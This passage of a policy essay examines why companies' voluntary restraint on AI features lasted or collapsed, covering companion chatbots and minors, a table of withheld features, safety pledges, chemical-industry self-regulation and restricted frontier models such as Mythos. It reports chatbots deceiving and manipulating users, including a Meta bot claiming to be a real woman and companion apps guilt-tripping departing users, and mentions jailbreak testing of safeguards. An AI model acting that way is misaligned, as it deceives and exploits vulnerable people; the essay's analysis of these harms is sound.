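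On 13 October, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
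- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which he called too broad. It would have barred companies from offering minors a chatbot that would foreseeably have sexually explicit exchanges with them or encourage self-harm.

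Character.AI went well beyond SB 243. On 29 October it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with its characters. The company said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others.

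Soon after the leak, Meta trained its chatbots to avoid romantic conversation with teenagers. In January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters everywhere until it had a new version with parental controls.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens for everyone it detects as under 18. This version avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

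The limits that companies announce do not always work. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates products for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product failed in five key areas, and *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that its guardrails did not work as promised.

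Replika's record is similar. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of users' complaints about the app, quotes one user who said the chatbot kept sexualising them after they said they were a minor. Italy's data protection authority later fined Luka, Replika's developer, €5 million and found that its newer age checks still had several weaknesses, according to *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board.

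Teenagers whom ChatGPT's age checks mistake for adults get the adult version, so OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode protects some of them.

### Why limits spread for children but not for adults

A parent whose child has died can sue, testify to lawmakers and hold a company's attention, as Garcia did, while a lonely 40-year-old rarely can. The expected legal and reputational damage from romantic chat with children (L in the two-firm example) therefore rose for every large company at once. A company that restricted teenagers in late 2025 also had less reason to fear that a large rival would welcome them, because the same journalists and regulators were watching its rivals too.

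The companies also had less to lose. Character.AI could keep more than 90% of its users, and Meta makes its money from advertising on apps that teenagers would still use. But there was demand among teenagers. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 72% had used an AI companion at least once.

SB 243 only partly explains the companies' restrictions, because it requires reminders and some limits on explicit content but does not ban open-ended chat or romantic language. Character.AI and Meta probably also feared larger damages in court and stricter laws to come. New York's legislature gave final approval in June 2026 to a bill that would ban companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

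Congress is further from agreement. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that the House passed a package of child safety bills in June 2026. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, some of which cover chatbots, and that several senators have called the House package "toothless".

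Technology companies have also tried to shape these laws. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found them pushing for wording that would exempt some of their key products. A company can sincerely want to protect children and still prefer a definition of "companion chatbot" that covers only its competitors' products.

Some critics think the limits for children go too far. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills and argues that age verification and blanket bans repeat mistakes from social media policy. She prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms, so that children can still use helpful tools. Her argument is stronger against banning chatbots altogether than against banning romantic role-play with a 13-year-old, which almost nobody defends.

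*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that OpenAI's teen version proves the company can switch off harmful features and chooses not to for adults. OpenAI can switch them off, but a limit that suits a 14-year-old may still be wrong for an adult. Whether it is wrong depends partly on how companion chatbots affect the adults who use them.

### What studies of companion use have found

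The research is better on companionship in general than on sexual chat. In experiments led by De Freitas, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least for a short time. Users of these apps are often lonely to begin with, so this is a real benefit.

Longer studies are less encouraging. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but these differences had fairly small effects. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

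Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested causation more directly in a late-2025 study, using randomised trials with 3,532 people to vary how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no discernible improvement in their psychological or social health.

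In a Stanford-led study of 1,131 Character.AI users, those who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used the app heavily and had little support from other people. Because this was a survey, it can't show whether using the app for companionship lowered people's wellbeing or whether people with lower wellbeing were more likely to use it that way.

These studies suggest that companion chatbots comfort many people briefly, do little measurable good over a month, and may encourage dependence in some. They don't show that most adult users suffer serious harm, and they don't separate erotic chat from friendship. OpenAI gave the lack of hard data on intimate chats as a reason for shelving adult mode, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026).

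### Should adults choose for themselves?

Altman's argument is good but incomplete. Adults can already buy erotic novels and films, a text conversation need not involve any real person besides the user, and a company that refuses is making a moral choice for its customers. Refusing also hurts people with few alternatives, including some who are ill, disabled or grieving. One user Tong interviewed had turned to Replika, with his wife's blessing, while she was unwell.

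Unlike films, chatbots can remember their users, reply at any hour and change after an update, which weakens the comparison. People also grow attached to chatbots that companies don't market as companions. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some ChatGPT users grieved so publicly that the company restored it to paying customers within days.

Some adults are also in a poor position to choose. In 2025 Reuters reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose mental abilities had declined after a stroke. A flirtatious Meta chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train and died of his injuries. A rule against chatbots claiming to be human might have helped him, though a rule against sexual content would have done little.

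The companies' incentives are another reason for doubt. De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that the chatbots often replied with guilt trips, neediness or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments, these tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye.

This evidence makes a fairly weak case for keeping erotic text from willing adults and a much stronger one against particular chatbot designs. A company could sell erotica to adults and still design its chatbot not to claim to be human or plead with someone who is trying to log off.

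## What separates restraint that lasted from restraint that collapsed?

Restraint lasted best where the company lost little by it, where someone could take the company to court, and where outsiders could see what it was doing. None of these conditions was enough on its own. They were also much more effective at making companies keep their word than at keeping features off the market.

| Feature | Company | Form of restraint | How long | Company's position in December 2026 | Available elsewhere? |
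|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning | OpenAI | Small preview, then gated access | 20 months, then gated | Relaxed | Yes |
| Voice cloning (VALL-E 2) | Microsoft | Never released | Since 2024 | Holds, but Microsoft sells other cloning to approved customers | Yes |
| Open speech model (VibeVoice) | Microsoft | Code removed after launch | Since September 2025 | Holds | Yes, as copies |
| Voice resembling a star (Sky) | OpenAI | Removed after launch | Since May 2024 | Holds | Yes, with cloning tools |
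| Editing photos of faces | OpenAI | Ban | Under six months in 2022 | Dropped | Yes |
| Pictures of public figures | OpenAI | Ban on requests by name | 2023 to March 2025 | Dropped | Yes |
| Sexual images of real people | OpenAI, Google | Ban | Since their first image tools | Holds, with lapses | Yes |
| Face recognition for police | Amazon | Moratorium | Since June 2020 | Holds, in narrower terms | Yes |
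| Face recognition for police | Microsoft | Moratorium until a national law | Since June 2020 | Holds | Yes |
| "General purpose" face recognition | IBM | Left the business | About two months | Kept in name only | Yes |
| Naming strangers from photos | Google | Never released | Since 2011 | Holds | Yes |
| Naming people through glasses | Meta | Code removed, no promise | Since June 2026 | Holds so far | Only to skilled programmers |
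| Erotic role-play | Replika | Removed after launch | Seven weeks | Restored for existing users | Yes |
| Erotic chat | OpenAI | Shelved before launch | Since March 2026 | Holds so far | Yes |
| Romantic chat with minors | Character.AI, Meta | Age limits | Since autumn 2025 | Holds | Less easily than before |

Ten of the fifteen restrictions still stand, at least in their main terms. Naming passers-by through smart glasses is the only feature that has mostly stayed off the market.

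### How much fifteen cases can show

Fifteen cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent. Six come from OpenAI, and Amazon, IBM and Microsoft made their announcements within four days of each other. Four of the ten surviving restrictions began in the second half of 2025 or later, so they have had little time to fail.

The table also leaves out every feature that a company shelved without telling anyone. Google's face identification would be missing if Eric Schmidt had not mentioned it at a conference. If companies quietly drop many projects and never return to them, restraint lasts more often than the table suggests.

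Several causes usually acted at once. OpenAI's adult mode had at least six plausible reasons to fail within a few months, and nobody can test whether it would still have failed if one of them had been absent.

Companies also describe commercial decisions as ethical ones. IBM cited concerns about racial profiling when it gave up a business that reportedly earned it little. If some of the cases in the table were companies closing weak products, restraint that gives up little revenue will look more durable than it is, because companies have little reason to bring such products back.

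For these reasons, the most useful evidence comes from pairs of cases that are alike in most respects.

### Revenue forgone

Amazon and Clearview AI both offered face recognition to American police in early 2020 and faced public anger over it. Amazon stopped. Clearview, which depended on police sales, carried on despite having worse legal trouble than Amazon.

Other cases also suggest that restraint is more likely to last when less business is at stake. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors when they made up less than a tenth of its users. Replika removed a feature that many subscribers were paying for, and restored it for them within weeks. IBM abandoned its restraint when the British government offered it contracts worth about £60 million in total.

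Voice cloning fits this pattern less well. OpenAI had a price list ready and still kept the feature from nearly everyone for 20 months, so it presumably gave up real sales. OpenAI probably gave up little by refusing to draw public figures, yet it dropped that rule. Restraint is easier to keep when a company gives up little, but the company can still change its mind about whether the restriction is right.

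Companies also don't publish the revenue they forgo, so outsiders infer the cost partly from what the companies did. This makes the explanation easier to confirm than it should be.

### Victims who can sue, and regulators

The availability of a feature on Amazon's Ring cameras comes close to a controlled experiment. Amazon offers Familiar Faces in Ohio but not in Illinois, Texas or Portland. The company, product and competitors are the same in all these places, and only the law differs.

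Amazon withholds the feature in Illinois and also in Texas, where only the attorney general can sue. Lasting restraint therefore seems to depend on whether somebody can bring an expensive case, even if that isn't the victim.

The threat of lawsuits has not always been enough to restrain companies. Meta had chatbots of Taylor Swift, and it worked on NameTag even after two large settlements. Laws are also harder to enforce when a company moves offshore, as PimEyes did.

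The effect of a threatened law is harder to test, because almost every company in the table faced such a threat. Character.AI went well beyond California's new rules for companion chatbots, which suggests it feared stricter ones. But Amazon and Microsoft have kept their limits on police sales for six years, although Congress has passed no law on the subject.

### Whether outsiders can detect a breach

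Meta left the code for NameTag in its app for months, then removed it the day after WIRED described it. The publicity had changed overnight, but the law, the likely revenue and the competition had not.

X's response to the Grok scandal looks similar, because X restricted only the public account. But British online safety law has much the same gap, so we can't tell from this case whether X was responding to scrutiny or to regulation.

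Publicity only works on companies with a reputation to protect. Nudify sites operate openly, and publicity doesn't seem to deter them. Restraint can also last with little outside scrutiny. Amazon appears to have kept the core of its moratorium, though hardly anyone could check. But it also narrowed the wording over the years, a kind of change that few people notice.

Outsiders can tell that a company has broken a promise only if the promise makes clear what would count as breaking it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the documents in which twelve AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has done what it promised.

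Public access to information may be getting worse. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have companies disclose information privately. This helps the officials who receive it but not reporters and independent researchers, who exposed NameTag.

### Causes with weaker support

Competition can't explain why some restraint lasted and some collapsed, because rivals were already selling nearly every feature in the table, including the ones that companies went on withholding. It is still a common explanation for broken promises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), for example, argues that when one AI laboratory weakens its safety standards, the market gives others an incentive to follow.

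Rivals may still affect when a company releases a feature. OpenAI allowed face edits four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. But it did not follow Grok in letting users undress strangers in images, and it shelved erotic chat while xAI was selling it. Competition explains much better why withheld features reached the market anyway than why a company abandoned its own restraint.

Pressure from staff and investors has a mixed record. Amazon's employees and shareholders protested before its moratorium, and OpenAI's investors questioned adult mode before the company shelved it, but OpenAI had earlier overridden the unanimous advice of its own wellbeing council. Internal objections seem to have more effect once a project already looks like a poor investment.

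App stores and payment firms could in principle restrain many small suppliers at once, which no single developer can do, because those suppliers depend on them. But the only clear success among these cases is the card processors' pressure on Civitai, and one success is too little evidence to judge by.

Whether a company can undo a release mainly affects whether the feature stays on the market. OpenAI could remove the Sky voice by withdrawing it from its own servers, but copies of VibeVoice survived when Microsoft withdrew the code after 11 days. A company that keeps control of its software can also restore a feature as easily as it withdrew it. Facebook is a rare example of a company that made its own restraint harder to reverse, by deleting its face templates.

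### Scoring the promises made to the White House

Studies that score many companies at once offer a check on these cases. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and publishing their limitations. None involves withholding a feature, but how companies follow them shows how they treat promises that carry no penalty.

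*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage from the original text. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the passage described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

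The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights from theft. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir has full credit in the score sheet but zero in the introduction. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies got no points. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

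The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made audio and images. Half of the companies earned those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 84%.

Every company published its models' capabilities, which is also a good way to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. In the feature cases, too, companies found promises easier to keep when doing so required little sacrifice or helped sales.

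The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may help companies keep their promises, but the members also include some of the largest developers, which can afford more staff to write and publish safety documents.

The study measures disclosure more directly than conduct. A company with excellent security might have good reason not to disclose it, and would score zero. A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed what a company did, because Wang and colleagues had no record of what it would have done without them.

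### Newer promises, and how companies revise them

The closest follow-ups from 2026 cover a later set of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Eight of the 20 signatories had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' published frameworks and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. Three-quarters of these changes weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. But the companies also added 173 new commitments.

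Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own summary of the revision. On a strict reading, 64% of significant changes failed this test. On a lenient reading, which accepts a vague mention of the general area, 30% failed. On the strict reading, 70% of changes that weakened a commitment failed, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

One explanation is that companies prefer not to publicize promises they have weakened. Zhu does not claim that they hide these changes on purpose, since the people who write the summaries may be more excited about what is new. Either way, the public is less likely to hear about a weakened promise. The figures warrant some caution because Claude models did much of the coding, only Zhu checked it by hand, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

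The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reached a similar conclusion. Its seven reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. The index also records that between 2024 and 2026 the same four companies gradually reversed bans on military use of their technology. Military contracts can be lucrative, so the reversal fits the idea that restraint weakens as its cost rises.

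Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received the lowest grade, told Axios that the method penalises developers of open models. Those objections apply more to the grades than to the reversals, which anyone can check against the companies' published policies.

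### Evidence from the chemical industry

Researchers have studied voluntary promises for much longer in the chemical industry. A series of accidents in the 1980s, above all the one at Bhopal in India that killed thousands, ruined the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

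*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether self-regulation reduced pollution. It used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They classified a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than that.

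Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join the programme. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, an approach that relies on the few firms that joined or left partway through. They therefore advised caution about saying the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress without having done more than the rest of the industry.

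They argue that membership protected firms that had not earned it. The codes specified management practices but set no targets for reducing pollution. Companies graded themselves, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A poor performer could therefore join, look the same as a good one, and attract less criticism.

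The study's models explain little of the variation between firms, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly than others. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used more years of data and a method designed to account for firms choosing whether to join, and it found a worse result. Plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

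The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and found that membership reduced accidents. This may be because an explosion makes the news and destroys the owner's property, while a steady solvent leak is just recorded in a database. If so, the chemical industry resembles the AI companies, which were most careful about harms that outsiders could see and that also hurt the company.

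The programme also seems to have helped with the reputation problem that inspired it. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the programme began. So an industry can apparently repair its shared reputation without doing much about its pollution.

### Do inspections and penalties fix self-regulation?

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's programme, whose association twice passed its own findings about a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs penalties applied by informed outsiders.

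The chemical association later adopted part of this advice by requiring independent certification from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. Perhaps the auditors mostly confirmed that companies had the required management practices, which did not include a limit on pollution.

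Government inspection looks more promising. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a bad compliance record were much less likely to follow through.

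A company that volunteers only because a regulator has threatened it may be doing so for show, which could explain the finding about threats. Penalties do usually improve compliance, though, and Short and Toffel still conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Short also told Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". Reporters and privacy groups provided that scrutiny of Meta's glasses.

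King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and have a clear and impartial way to judge compliance. Most of the AI restrictions in the table faced such pressure, at least for a while, but very few had anyone impartial to judge whether the company was complying.

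### Does restraint anticipate the law or shape it?

Some economists think voluntary restraint is mostly a response to laws that companies expect. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models citizens who have to spend time and money to get a law passed. Companies can therefore avoid the law by improving just enough that campaigning no longer seems worth the trouble. The theory predicts that companies will clean up more where a law is more likely. The economists used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a proxy for that threat, and found that this growth led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals.

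This kind of restraint can still give the public some improvement without a political fight, but it can also prevent a stronger law. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) describes research in which the number of participating companies did more to reduce support for regulation than the strictness of their promises. An industry that wants to avoid a law may therefore do best by getting every company to sign a weak promise.

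Much of the AI record fits this theory. Character.AI restricted minors about two weeks after California passed its chatbot law, while stricter bills were under discussion. Nash likewise observed that trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments already distrusted. But the theory can explain almost anything, because some legislator is usually considering a bill.

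A fairer test is whether restraint fades when a law becomes unlikely. Microsoft's limits on American police are still in place years after the 2020 reform bill failed, and the company has added more. That counts against the theory that companies hold back only because they expect a law, although Microsoft also gave up little by imposing the limits.

The opposing view is that the law sometimes follows company norms. OpenAI and Google barred sexual images of real people years before the EU required image generators to have safeguards against them. Once a large company has done something, its competitors find it harder to tell legislators that it can't be done. Stelling and colleagues argue similarly that one company's specific commitment in a safety framework is evidence that others could make it too.

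Those frameworks are the clearest example of a voluntary practice becoming law. Companies began publishing them by choice, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law now build on them. The California law has in turn influenced Anthropic's writing. Zhu found that a passage in one of the company's newer documents follows the law almost word for word.

Turning promises into law can also discourage companies from making them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a company can lower its risk of fines by promising less. There is little evidence yet that the law has had this effect. Before it took effect in January 2026, 78% of the traced changes in revisions with a public summary weakened commitments, compared with 72% afterwards. But Zhu compared only eight such revisions, and companies were already weakening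 most of the commitments they changed.

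## What does this record predict for dangerous capabilities of frontier models?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The abilities that cause particular worry are attacking computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, and carrying out AI research with little supervision. The record of product features suggests that developers will restrict who can use these abilities and loosen the restrictions in stages, and that the restrictions will lose much of their benefit as rivals catch up. But a company can still use a model it refuses to sell, which hardly mattered for voice cloning.

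### How dangerous capabilities differ from product features

| | Who is harmed | Who could sue | Who can build it | Open-weight models | What outsiders can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied voices, faces and images | The person copied or identified | That person, in some places | Many firms, including start-ups | Already capable | Most products |
| Cyberattack skill | Owners and users of the hacked system | Victims who can trace the attack to a model | A few leading developers, with others close behind | Months behind | Released models |
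| Help with biological weapons | Possibly whole populations | Victims, though damages could exceed the company's assets | Much the same developers | Probably months behind | Released models |
| Autonomous AI research | Nobody in particular at first | Nobody obvious | Developers with a great deal of computing power | Probably months behind | Very little |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025.

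The threat of lawsuits and outside scrutiny helped keep companies holding back product features, but it is weaker for dangerous capabilities. A hospital whose records are stolen may never learn which model the thief used, and so which company to sue. Nobody outside a company can examine a model that stays on its servers.

Holding back a dangerous capability also costs a developer more than holding back a product feature. OpenAI could drop the Sky voice and keep the rest of ChatGPT, but a developer can't so easily remove hacking skill from a model that programmers pay for. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI considers cyberattack ability increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Developers therefore have a strong reason to look for ways to sell the model while blocking its most dangerous uses.

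On the other hand, a catastrophe caused by one developer could ruin all of them, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model this kind of shared risk favours mutual restraint.

### GPT-2, the first model withheld as dangerous

In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse cheaply. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

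Other groups replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five of them. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science graduates from Brown University, published theirs on 22 August. They estimated that the computing had cost about $50,000.

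When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also cited research in which people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter version. This evidence doesn't show whether the caution was necessary. The staged release may have prevented some misuse, or GPT-2 may have been of little use to propagandists, who could already hire people to write.

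The delay gave OpenAI about six months before anyone published a copy of the full-sized model. Few people could copy a frontier model for $50,000 today, but OpenAI's competitors have far more money than the two graduates who made that copy.

### Anthropic restricts Mythos

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it.

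Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Vetted organisations got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

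Anthropic may have been close to finishing its safeguards on 2 June, or it may have settled for weaker ones than it had described. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks dangerous abilities of all kinds. But Anthropic said someone would probably find one eventually.

Anthropic kept its literal promise about Mythos Preview but withheld models of that class from the public for only about two months. OpenAI took 20 months to go from a small preview of voice cloning to wider sales. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current version, describes Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Customers who pass Anthropic's vetting therefore get the same model with fewer safeguards.

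### How OpenAI and the government responded

OpenAI responded within about a week with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive security work. According to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026), OpenAI was expanding its approval programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, a much larger group than Anthropic's.

In late April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model had passed 52.4%. A later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

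OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on sale about two weeks after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos, a model with similar skill at finding security vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that the OpenAI model was generally available and linked to an analysis suggesting that a smaller, cheaper model could do as well with more help from the user.

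OpenAI still restricted who could buy some of that skill. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary version refuses to write an attack for a published flaw, while approved defenders get working code. Testing an attack against a live system requires GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has stricter checks on its users. Both companies therefore restricted the most dangerous uses, although a determined user may still get past the safeguards on a public model. Close competitors agreed less about most product features.

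On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off for all its customers to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* objected that the government had shown the company only a narrow way around the safeguards, which turned up minor flaws that GPT-5.5 could also find. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

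None of this was voluntary for Anthropic. It shows how quickly a government can act when it sees a threat to national security. By contrast, Congress has passed no law on police face recognition in the six years since Amazon and Microsoft asked for one.

### Moonshot cuts hacking skill from an open model

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, could not rely on vetting customers because it publishes its models' weights. Nobody can recall published weights, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice. So before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

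| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over Kimi K3, so Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than its last one.

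Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push the absolute limit of cyber capability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The scores fit that aim, since K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model without the cuts and fell just short of it with them. However, anyone who wants the open model that scored higher on this hacking test can download DeepSeek's.

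The cuts don't seem to have made Moonshot's model much worse at ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests that developers can separate hacking skill from ordinary programming to some extent, so they would give up less by holding back dangerous capabilities.

Removing the material is probably also a stronger safeguard than training a model to refuse. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro would have to train it on what Moonshot left out, though a well-funded group could presumably do that.

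### Withholding a discovery

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected.

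Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently. In July it published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. The company evidently does not routinely withhold cryptographic research.

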